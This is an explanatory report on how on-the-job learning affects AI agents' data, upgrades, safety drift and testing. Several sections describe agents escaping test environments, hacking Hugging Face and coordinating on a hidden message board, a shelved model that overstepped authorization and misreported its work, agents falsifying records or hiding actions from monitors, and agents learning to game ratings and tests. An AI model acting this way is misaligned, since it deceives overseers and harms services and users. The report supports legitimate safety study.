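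How long chats are kept also affects what an assistant can remember. ChatGPT's business plans save chats indefinitely unless the user deletes them, but administrators on the Enterprise plan can set a limit of 90 days or more. OpenAI warns that a shorter limit leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to refer to. Suppose an employee spends January working out with ChatGPT how to close the year's accounts. Under a 90-day limit, that chat will be gone by the following January, and the lesson will be lost unless someone has saved it elsewhere. Administrators can also choose which internal sources ChatGPT may connect to, which limits what it can learn about the firm.

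### Consumer accounts

Developers have much more freedom to train on consumers' chats. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* explains that the company used to promise not to do so, with exceptions such as conversations flagged for a safety review. In 2025 Anthropic began asking users whether it could train on their chats. If they agree, it can keep their data for five years, and if they refuse, the existing 30-day limit still applies. Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training, but deleting one can't remove what an existing model has already learned from it.

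According to AINews (2025), the change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, and existing users had to accept the new terms by 28 September 2025. AINews also relays TechCrunch's concern that the design of the request might nudge people towards sharing their data. OpenAI's opt-out for ChatGPT may have a similar effect, because few people change their settings. But pooling doesn't require everyone's data. Even if 95% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users opted out, 60 million would still be sharing theirs.

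The rules depend on the account, not the kind of work. Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code when someone uses it through a Pro or Max plan. A programmer who uses a personal plan at work could therefore send an employer's code into shared training, even if the employer's own contract with Anthropic forbids such training.

### A bank and a budgeting app

Suppose one developer supplies a bank and also runs a budgeting app. The bank has 20,000 agents checking loan applications under a business contract. The app has 5 million users on consumer terms, and most of them have allowed training on their data.

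In March, one of the bank's agents notices that a series of forged payslips all have the tax code in the wrong place. It saves a note, which the bank shares with its other agents. Rival banks that rent the same model don't get the note, so they may go on accepting the forgeries.

Meanwhile, the app keeps counting transfers between people's own accounts as income, and thousands of users correct it. The developer uses those corrections to train its next model, which it also supplies to the bank. The bank's agents then get better at reading applicants' statements. Data isolation therefore keeps the bank's own data out of training but doesn't stop the bank from benefiting from consumers' corrections.

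An upgrade might also use no customer data. If a developer found a much more efficient way for models to learn and used it in its own data centre, as in Greenblatt's arithmetic about 3,300 lifetimes, the bank's contract wouldn't affect the result.

If an independent company had built the app on the developer's API, the developer's business terms would keep the users' chats out of the developer's training by default. But that company could still collect the chats, with the users' permission, and train its own model.

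### How long the bank can wait

Software that uses an API specifies a model by name. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the names included "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" and "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" (TestingCatalog, 2025). A dated name normally refers to one fixed version, while a name ending in "latest" switches to a newer one when the model's developer chooses. Using the dated name is called pinning the version. The bank would probably pin its version, because it wants to test a model before letting it judge loans.

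Pinning keeps the weights the same, but the bank's agents can still write notes and build tools. The agents could end up behaving quite differently from the ones the bank approved, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

A pin also lasts only until the developer stops running that version. If the developer gives six months' notice, the bank has six months to test a replacement and move its agents over. After that, the bank can't return to the old version, even if the new one turns out to be worse.

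New models may arrive faster than a cautious customer can approve them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. A bank that took 90 days to approve the first would have finished on 2 December, about two weeks after the second came out. The bank could skip versions, but each upgrade would then be larger and harder to test.

Delaying an upgrade can also be expensive. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If costs fell as much for loan applications, a bank spending £3 million a year on the older model would save over £2 million by switching.

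Developers can also slow a release with a staged rollout. They give the new version to a small share of users first, then to more users only if no fault appears. Engineers call the first stage a canary release.

Suppose the budgeting app handles 10 million sessions a day and the developer sends 1% of them to a new version. If the new version misreads a payslip in one session out of 20,000, about five of those 100,000 sessions will go wrong on the first day. Someone still has to recognise five scattered mistakes as a new fault. A fault that affects only tax returns might not appear if the canary release takes place in June.

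OpenAI's recent rollouts have been short. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT users and the API "over the coming days". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day, 17 November. API customers who had pinned an earlier version could stay on it, so not every agent changed that day. Still, a few days is only long enough to catch crashes and obvious misbehaviour.

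If a fault gets through, the developer can roll back to the previous version, which took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o. The bank could roll back its own agents by changing the model's name in its settings, as long as the developer hadn't retired the old version.

| Control | Lessons going to other customers | A better model arriving | Learning inside the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on business data | Blocks the direct route | No effect | No effect |
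| 90-day limit on chats | Little further effect | No effect | Limits which past chats ChatGPT can use |
| Pinned version | No effect | Delays it, at most until retirement | Fixes the weights, but not the notes |
| Staged rollout | No effect | Delays it, recently by days | No effect |

The bank might combine these controls by pinning its version, then trying a new one on 200 of its 20,000 agents for a month before moving the rest. The app's users can't do this if the developer changes the model for them. A sudden improvement would therefore probably reach consumers first, and banks would have some time to see how it affected those consumers.

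### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A developer can also stop its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, but continued work on customer products. It also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for some tasks, including ones where they could execute code. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

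In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The pause therefore kept these models from acting as agents as well as from learning.

OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it had restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference". That wording suggests that the pause applied to OpenAI's own use of the models and that customers' agents kept running. OpenAI also released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the pause, in the week before 29 September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar,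 2026).

The pause therefore slowed future upgrades only slightly. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by 6–7% in 11 days. But OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It then fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access before training resumed.

On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

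### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, and it was less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. In tests, this persistence sometimes led it to try to use tools or services without proper permission. It was also more prone to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In late September, OpenAI held the model back, saying it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about its work.

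The previous model had done well on a similar test. The Hugging Face incident had prompted OpenAI to build an evaluation of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Good results from one version therefore don't guarantee good results from the next, even when the developer is working on the problem. OpenAI caught the decline because it was testing for this kind of behaviour, whereas it hadn't been testing for flattery in GPT-4o.

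The delay to customers was fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days past the planned October launch for a new Astra. Origo adds that OpenAI may use the base of the shelved model for further training. Useful abilities from the unreleased model could then appear in a later one.

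This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will give up a planned release for safety reasons. The decision is more impressive because OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers at the time. But GPT-6.1 Astra was only one of a series of models released in quick succession. A developer would find it harder to hold back a model that could do most office work if a rival were about to release a similar one.

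### What still crosses the wall

A developer can find out where its agents fail even if it is banned from training on customer data. Anthropic may use any feedback that a business customer chooses to give it about its services. Its Clio system also analyses patterns of use, and Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* help pages explain how it does this while protecting users' data. If statistics showed that agents often failed on refundable deposits, a developer could invent thousands of invoices and train the next model on them. Every customer would then get an agent that was better at deposits, without any customer's invoice entering the training data.

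This route is slower than training directly on agents' work because someone has to identify the problem and create practice tasks for it. It also loses detail. Statistics might show that deposits cause problems, but they wouldn't include the haulier's £12 charge and probably wouldn't show a forgery that only one bank had seen.

Agents might also get through a data wall that their developer meant to keep. In OpenAI's security tests, research systems that the company had told to look for weaknesses escaped from restricted environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries. The tests don't show that customers' data has leaked this way, but they show that a bank's contract with a developer protects the bank's data only as far as the software enforces it.

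### Learning inside a large company

A company can still pool what its own agents learn when its data is kept separate from other customers' data. Google promises not to use Workspace content to train Gemini models "outside your domain" without permission, which doesn't rule out training within the customer's organisation. OpenAI says a customer's custom models belong to that customer alone and that it doesn't share them with anyone else.

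A large bank might lose surprisingly little by keeping to itself. Under the invented formula used earlier, in which errors fall in proportion to N^−0.1, the bank's 20,000 agents would reduce their error rate to

20,000^−0.1 ≈ 37%

of what a single agent would have. A pool of a million agents would reduce it to 25%. The bank would thus get 63 of the possible 75 percentage points of improvement without sharing anything. The wholesaler, with one agent, would get none. If the formula is even roughly right, walls would split a fleet-wide jump into a number of private ones, each inside a company large enough to learn alone. These could start at different times, but a popular new training method might set many of them off within a few months.

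A company that runs an open-weight model can train it on any data the company may lawfully use and give the result to all its agents the same afternoon, without a supplier's permission. It would stage the rollout only if it chose to. Open-weight models lag the leading closed models by a few months, which limits upgrades of this kind but doesn't prevent them.

### Pressure to change the terms

Suppliers can rewrite their terms, and Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its own. It relaxed its promise to consumers in 2025, while the later version of its commercial terms widened the ban on training. The difference makes commercial sense because a bank has lawyers who read the terms and can switch suppliers if it dislikes them.

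Stronger on-the-job learning would increase the pressure to train on customer data, because each week of an agent's work would be worth more as training material. Most of the business terms already permit training if the customer agrees. A developer could offer a discount in return for permission, or reserve its best model for customers that contribute data. Under the second option, the bank could no longer benefit from what other people teach the model without contributing its own data.

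Banks would probably refuse to share data the longest, since they don't want rivals to benefit from their methods and can learn a good deal from their own agents. Small firms would gain more from pooling data and have less to protect. If the wholesaler could halve its agent's mistakes by ticking a box to share its data, it might well do so, and so might the other 9,999 firms.

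## Could an agent become dangerous through its work without anyone noticing?

An agent can become less safe just by doing its job. Researchers have shown this in experiments, both by training models on harmless material and by letting agents build up notes. A firm using such an agent might not notice, because the usual effect was that it refused fewer harmful requests, and staff at a wholesaler, for example, have no reason to make any. None of these experiments shows an agent acquiring a lasting dangerous goal. The case that this could happen still rests mostly on argument.

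### Three routes to different goals

The June 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways learning on the job could change what an agent pursues.

An agent learns whatever its job rewards. Developers can remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour, but nobody screens the tasks in a job this way. Suppose a wholesaler judges its accounts agent by how little the books show the firm owes at the end of each month. The agent might learn to pay suppliers sooner, or it might learn to leave invoices unentered until the first of the next month. Subramani and colleagues compare this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour. The closest AI example they give is an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written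 it.

Such a lesson could also change how the agent behaves outside the job. In research on "emergent misalignment", models trained on insecure code also misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming. Nobody can yet predict well which narrow lessons will generalise like this.

An agent could also become dangerous by reflecting on its values. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His example is a person with ordinary moral views who becomes a utilitarian. An AI agent might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest, decide that one matters more, and save that conclusion for later sessions. Developers may even encourage such thinking, since Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them.

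The change could be for the better, as when people extend their moral concern to animals. But this route is conjecture. The examples come from human philosophers, and Subramani and colleagues say that several other researchers disagree with them about whether reflection would start the process.

Goals could also spread from one instance to another. Adele Lopez has documented a weak form of this in "spiral personas", characters that chatbots take on in some conversations. A chatbot in character persuades users to bring up the persona in other chats and to post text online that helps other people summon it. In those cases people had to carry the text, but a shared memory bank or shared weights would let goals pass directly between instances. Claude Code agents working on the same task already share a file of instructions. Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence would spread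 especially well, because an agent that had it would also have a reason to pass it on, though this too is conjecture.

The three could work together. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a general goal while reflecting, and pass it to the rest of the fleet. Only the first of these steps has much experimental support.

### Five thousand maths problems

Training a model on something harmless can undo its earlier training to refuse harmful requests. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, to refuse such requests, then trained it further on a new task, as a customer might. After 5,000 school maths problems, it gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests. The figure was 46.4% after 10,000 programming examples and only 6.2% after 5,000 film reviews.

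The best remedy they tested makes the model rehearse. A developer stores some harmful requests along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. While the model learns the new task, the training program also minimises any change in those scores:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × (change in the stored scores)²,

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. With 250 stored examples, this cut harmful answers after the maths training from 66.0% to 0.5%. The model's score on maths fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. In a version of the test where some of the training data was harmful, rehearsal also made the model refuse 14.4% of innocent requests that merely sounded alarming, compared with 1.3% without it.

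In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in newer models. They trained each model on 3,000 examples drawn at random from a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Harmful requests then succeeded 12.7% of the time with Qwen-2.5-7B, up from 2.1%, and 9.8% of the time with LLaMA-3.1-8B, up from 3.2%.

The most damaging examples were those that required the largest changes to the model's weights, often because their answers were very short where the model would have given a long one. Training Qwen on 3,000 of these raised the success rate to 18.4%, while training it on 3,000 examples from the middle of the range raised it only to 5.8%. This might matter for bookkeeping, where a manager's correction is often just an account number.

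These models are all small and at least two years old. A large developer would probably mix safety examples into any retraining, and the rehearsal results suggest that this works. But a firm that retrains an open-weight model on its own invoices may not know that it needs to include safety examples.

### When an agent learns from its own work

Agents can lose safe habits even when they produce their own lessons. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this "misevolution" and tests for it when agents' weights, notes, tools and working procedures change.

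To test notes, the researchers had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, fix bugs in ordinary software for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. To test procedures, they had a program make 20 attempts to improve the steps that an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B followed when it wrote code. They then asked both agents for harmful code, and later tried adding a short warning to the agents' instructions.

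| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Procedure | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Procedure | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warning to treat notes as references rather than rules restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without checking whether it fits the new case.

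Changing a model's weights did similar harm. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems and trains itself on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 steps of this training, its answers became steadily less safe, although the problems contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Rehearsal worked much better, which may mean that forgetting is easier to prevent than to repair, though the models and tests differed. After another agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, it stopped avoiding phishing websites.

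A different problem arose when agents reused tools they had written for earlier tasks. One agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence about drift, since each agent did only two tasks.

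### The refund at round 60

Drift can also be abrupt. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent saved a record of what it did and how customers rated it, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. They found in its records that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

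Ten questions are too few to show how common such breaks are, and the customers were simulated. But the mechanism is believable, and a manager reading the agent's ratings would have seen nothing wrong. If a fleet pooled its notes, thousands of agents could learn the same lesson.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand, in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In one, a medical agent that had received good feedback for reassuring people suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading history in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, no model gave an unsafe answer. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the 60% figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in real use.

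There is much less evidence about agents that run for months. The most striking numbers come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), in which an independent researcher simulated 847 workflows rather than measuring working agents. In the simulation, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures mostly reflect Rath's assumptions, because he used the simulation's own settings to decide what counted as correct.

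*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Rath for the idea that accumulated bias can pull an agent away from its instructions. It also describes more mundane kinds of drift. Repeated summarising might turn "the manager slightly prefers to pay on the 20th" into "always pay on the 20th". An agent can also save a clumsy workaround and never look for a better one. Chu adds the slow build-up of biased experience, which, like the £3 overcharges, contains no single harmful item for a filter to find.

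### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The clearest case of instances influencing one another at scale is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. The agents exchanged text, but their weights did not change, so the incident is evidence about message sharing among models with fixed weights.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, and the three spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and while looking for ways to cheat they found a place to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there in under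 a week, and about 700 joined the attack. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents active there took part, and most of them had joined soon after they arrived.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". Others pressed reluctant agents to sacrifice their own chance of passing so they could run experiments for the group. But messages could also lead agents to hold back. When one agent asked the board whether it should email a stranger to ask for access to some data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. At least one agent read about the attack, judged it malicious and stayed out.

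The board also preserved information after the agents using it had stopped running. Near the end of its run, one agent left a file of findings that a newcomer used to organise hundreds of others. An agent that found the board cluttered made itself a mailbox, and another agent copied the idea hours later. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages.

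It is less clear that the agents' goals changed. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, while 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. They had been trying to pass the test before they read any messages. The board seems to have changed what the agents were prepared to do, and for whom, more than what they wanted. Training may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to cooperate in certain cases, and agents had used unsanctioned boards during training since May. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose.

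No agent told a human what was going on, and the investigators found only three to six that even considered it.

### Readable is not the same as read

Optimists can fairly say that people would notice dangerous learning if agents learned through text. The Hugging Face agents reasoned in words, and often wrote that they were doing something they shouldn't. Even so, the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the AI made mistakes that took them some time to catch. Agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

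To judge how much people could see, it helps to ask how legible an update is and how tightly it is bounded, meaning how close the agent stays to the version the developer tested.

| | People can read it | People can't easily read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | A short notes file | A small add-on to the weights, retrained each week from the tested model |
| **Unbounded** | Notes, tools and procedures that an agent rewrites for months | Weights retrained each night from the previous night's version |

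At the bottom right, Subramani and colleagues see a further risk if many instances share the update. If an agent could also read and write a memory not stored in words, it could reason at length without leaving anything for a monitor to check.

Someone can read what an agent has learned and still miss the danger. Shao and colleagues read the procedure that cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%, and it looked harmless to them. It told the agent to write three answers and choose the best. But the chooser tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious software. Likewise, the agent that lost nearly half its refusals had saved strategies for fixing bugs, which someone checking for threats would probably have approved.

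A note may also fail to reflect what determines the agent's behavior. The accounts agent could save "check new bank details by phone" and go on paying without checking, because a hundred past payments in its memory went through without a call. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests testing for this by changing one thing in the memory, keeping the task and the history the same, and seeing what the agent does differently. At the wholesaler, someone could delete the line about phone calls and run the same payment again. If the agent did the same thing, the line wasn't affecting how it handled that payment. Testing a large memory this way would be slow, since the number of possible combinations of notes grows very quickly.

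Ordinary safety filters check prompts and responses, and *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for detecting drift while an agent runs, calls them "largely blind" to failures that come from memory. Deleting a bad note may not fix the problem, because a summary made from it might survive. The survey lists checking what remains after a deletion as an unsolved problem.

Changes to weights are harder to inspect, so developers have to rely on testing what the model does. A standard set of harmful requests was enough to reveal most of the losses described here, but someone had to run it again after the agent had learned. Such a test wouldn't reveal that an agent had begun to delay invoices unless someone had thought to test for that.

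### How far is too far?

The size of an update is a poor guide to how much it changes an agent. Alssum and colleagues trained only a small low-rank add-on, the kind a developer might give each customer, and it made the model answer two-thirds of harmful requests. The developer can remove such an add-on to recover the tested model. Deleting an agent's notes can also undo their effect, as long as the agent hasn't already acted on them.

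A limit on how far the weights may move would need to be set in the right place. Bach and colleagues build on earlier work which found that a safe model sits in a "safety basin". As researchers push its weights further in some direction, its answers stay safe for a while and then abruptly become unsafe. Near the edge of the basin, one small update could matter far more than all the earlier ones, and there might be little warning. By contrast, Absolute-Zero's decline was gradual. Pushing weights in an arbitrary direction isn't the same as training them, and it isn't clear whether a working agent would decline abruptly or gradually.

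It also matters which version a developer compares with. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each update loses 0.5% of the refusals that remain. A check that allowed a drop of up to one percentage point from the previous version would pass every update. After 100 of them, the model would refuse

99% × 0.995^100 ≈ 60%.

At one update every five hours, an invented rate, that would take three weeks. Whatever the rate, the third update would fail the same check if the developer compared each version with the original.

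An agent that sees how a monitor scores its work and learns from those scores is in effect training to get past the monitor, and can learn what to hide. Subramani and colleagues suggest skipping the learning update whenever the monitor rejects an output. They don't think this would make learning much less effective.

### What lasting memory could improve

A monitor can currently check an agent's actions and its reasoning in the moment. With a readable memory bank, it could also check what the agent knows and what it has concluded over months. A reader of the post suggests that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values better than its outputs do, and be harder to fake. That seems plausible for now, but it might become less true if agents learned that people were reading their memories.

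On-the-job learning could also make correction faster. When a model misbehaves after release, developers usually change its standing instructions, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night of the GPT-4o episode. A developer that could teach an agent new skills within hours might correct its conduct as quickly. Subramani and colleagues caution that a method that works for skills might not work for values. The rehearsal experiments are mildly encouraging, but they only preserved the model's existing habit of refusing, which is easier than teaching it a better one.

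Agents that remember their work might also explain it better. Suppose the manager asks on Friday why the accounts agent paid a haulier twice on Monday. An agent with no record of Monday can only guess, and its guess may sound right even if it's wrong. Even within a session, an agent may be unable to check why it did something, because some developers remove a model's earlier reasoning from its context. An agent with a detailed memory could give the real reason if it was honest, but the manager would still want a log that the agent couldn't edit.

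## Do safety tests and laws written for fixed models still work?

Safety tests still work on a model that keeps learning, but each result describes only the version tested and goes out of date as the model changes. A developer can retest one model that changes once a month, but nobody can test a million agents that each change every day, and researchers have only proposals for what to do instead. Several laws require a new assessment or report after a substantial change, but they leave developers a lot of room to decide what counts as substantial.

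### What a test result covers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes a government institute's tests and then learns from its users. Some are security researchers who discuss software flaws for good reasons, so CodeBot gets better at exploiting flaws. Others object when it refuses a request, and because many of them have a legitimate purpose, it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. After six months, the institute's report no longer describes the model in use.

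Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), identify two assumptions behind current tests: that a model behaves the same way over time, and that it behaves the same way for every user. In their notation, slightly simplified, a system draws its output from a distribution

p(output | z, x),

where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, including its weights, its notes and the contents of its context window. If z never changes, a tester who asks a question learns how the model will respond to anyone who asks it. If the system learns, z differs from one firm to the next and from March to June, and so may the response.

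On this view, an agent's notes matter as well as its weights. The Oxford post treats memory as a separate, easier problem because notes are easier to repair than weights, but easier repair doesn't help with testing. The coding agent whose notes cut its refusals nearly in half had the same weights throughout, so testing the model without its notes would not have revealed the drop.

Monitors used after a model's release have the same limitation, because developers tune them on the version they tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to do properly, or miss new kinds of failure.

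### Testing every version

The simplest remedy is to test again after each update. Stephanie Chan's keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, objects that current tests cost too much to run continually. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. The number of full rounds of testing needed in a year depends on how many separate models there are and how often each one changes:

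| Updates | One shared model | 500 company models | A million separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 6,000 | 12 million |
| Weekly | 52 | 26,000 | 52 million |
| Daily | 365 | 182,500 | 365 million |
| Every minute | 525,600 | 263 million | 526 billion |

Suppose, for illustration, that a full round of safety tests takes three weeks and costs £50,000. Testing one shared model after every daily update would cost about £18 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford. Delay would be the bigger problem, because by the time each round finished, customers would be using a version 21 updates newer. Testing 500 company models daily would cost about £9 billion a year, and testing a million separate agents even monthly would cost £600 billion a year.

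Pooled learning in shared weights is therefore the easiest kind to test. If agents learned separately, testers could check only a few of them.

A sample would still be useful. If one agent in 1,000 has become unsafe, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 3,000 is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%.

Testing a random sample of 3,000 agents would probably reveal a problem that was spreading through the fleet, such as a habit of granting refunds. But in a fleet of a million, the sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including the one agent that a fraudster had taught to skip approvals.

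Even this sample would cost £150 million at £50,000 a round, so it would need cheaper tests. Chan suggests probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. She says they perform about as well as monitors built from language models, at a fraction of the cost. She also suggests metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the behaviour stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and an accounts agent should book a deposit the same way whatever the haulier's name. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, which helps when the rules keep changing. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to systems that keep learning, and that they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

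A model that learns from all its experience can learn from its tests, just as it can from a monitor's scores. A developer could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. But releasing only the versions that scored well would still select for models that do well on those particular tests, whether or not they are safe.

### Deciding when to test again

A developer that can't test every version could test on a schedule, but doing the tests well may require long intervals between them. Anthropic's policy used to set a three-month interval. In 2024, one set of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their methods, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Six months was reasonable for models that changed only when Anthropic retrained them, but with a model that learned daily, it would leave about 180 untested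 versions between rounds.

Alternatively, the developer could test whenever the model had changed by a certain amount. The Oxford post calls such limits "drift bounds" and also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, though it considers neither idea fully developed. Since the size of a change in weights is a poor guide to its effects, the developer would do better to measure behaviour. It could send the model 1,000 harmful requests every day and order a full round of tests if refusals fell a percentage point below the original version's 99%. Chance alone would typically move the result by about

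√(0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points,

so a fall of a full point would usually mean that something had changed. With only 100 requests, chance could easily produce a fall that large, and the developer would keep ordering tests for nothing.

Even researchers who work on self-driving cars often don't compare each update with the original, though this seems an obvious precaution. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for repeated updates to the software that plans a car's movements. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks it reviews scores updates against the starting version or counts the situations in which the car got worse. None repeats the training with a different random seed either, so their results don't separate the effect of the order of lessons from chance variation.

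Some companies also compare versions in live use. *Position* (2026), a paper on learning after deployment, describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft alternates between versions of its software to measure their effects. This works well for comparing waiting times, but it is a poor way to look for rare and serious harm, since customers would have to suffer it first.

The Oxford post suggests that researchers may eventually be able to look inside the model instead. If they could identify, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update and perhaps notice them decaying before the model's behaviour changed. The post compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine rebuilds itself. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to track these features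 as the model learns.

### Forecasting where an agent is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the paths that a system's behaviour could take, so that evaluators don't have to test every agent at every step. For a bank's loan agents, the method would work like this:

1. Evaluators put copies of the agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, where the copies work through many sessions in parallel. The evaluators script some of the inputs and simulate applicants and managers who react to what the agent does. They may also let the agent choose some of its own next steps.
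2. The copies get feedback and learn from it in the same way as the real product.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do.
4. The evaluators use these records to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts how an agent will change, given its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.
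5. After release, the monitor makes forecasts for the bank's real agents. It raises an alarm if one seems to be heading towards unsafe behaviour, becomes hard to predict, or may be under attack.

The sandbox mainly shows how likely an agent is to develop unwanted behavior through ordinary work, while the forecasts are more useful for detecting someone deliberately steering it.

This could require far less testing than checking every agent. If evaluators ran 500 copies and tested each copy 12 times, they would need 6,000 rounds of testing for each released model, however many agents its customers used. Testing a million agents monthly would take 12 million rounds a year. But the saving depends on good forecasts, and Pacchiardi and colleagues offer no experiments or cost figures. The nearest example they cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's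 behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window. Forecasting the effects of months of notes or retraining is probably much harder.

The sandbox would also have to resemble real work. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues that sandbox results support a claim about deployment only under explicit assumptions, such as that the sandbox is realistic and covers enough of the situations the system will meet. An agent that recognised the sandbox might behave differently there than in deployment.

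Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two deeper obstacles. One is chaos. A forecast assumes that two similar agents with similar experiences will stay similar, but in a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. If a difference starts at d₀ and doubles every T weeks, then after t weeks it is

d₀ × 2^(t/T).

Measuring an agent's starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 3.3 weeks if the forecast error doubled every week.

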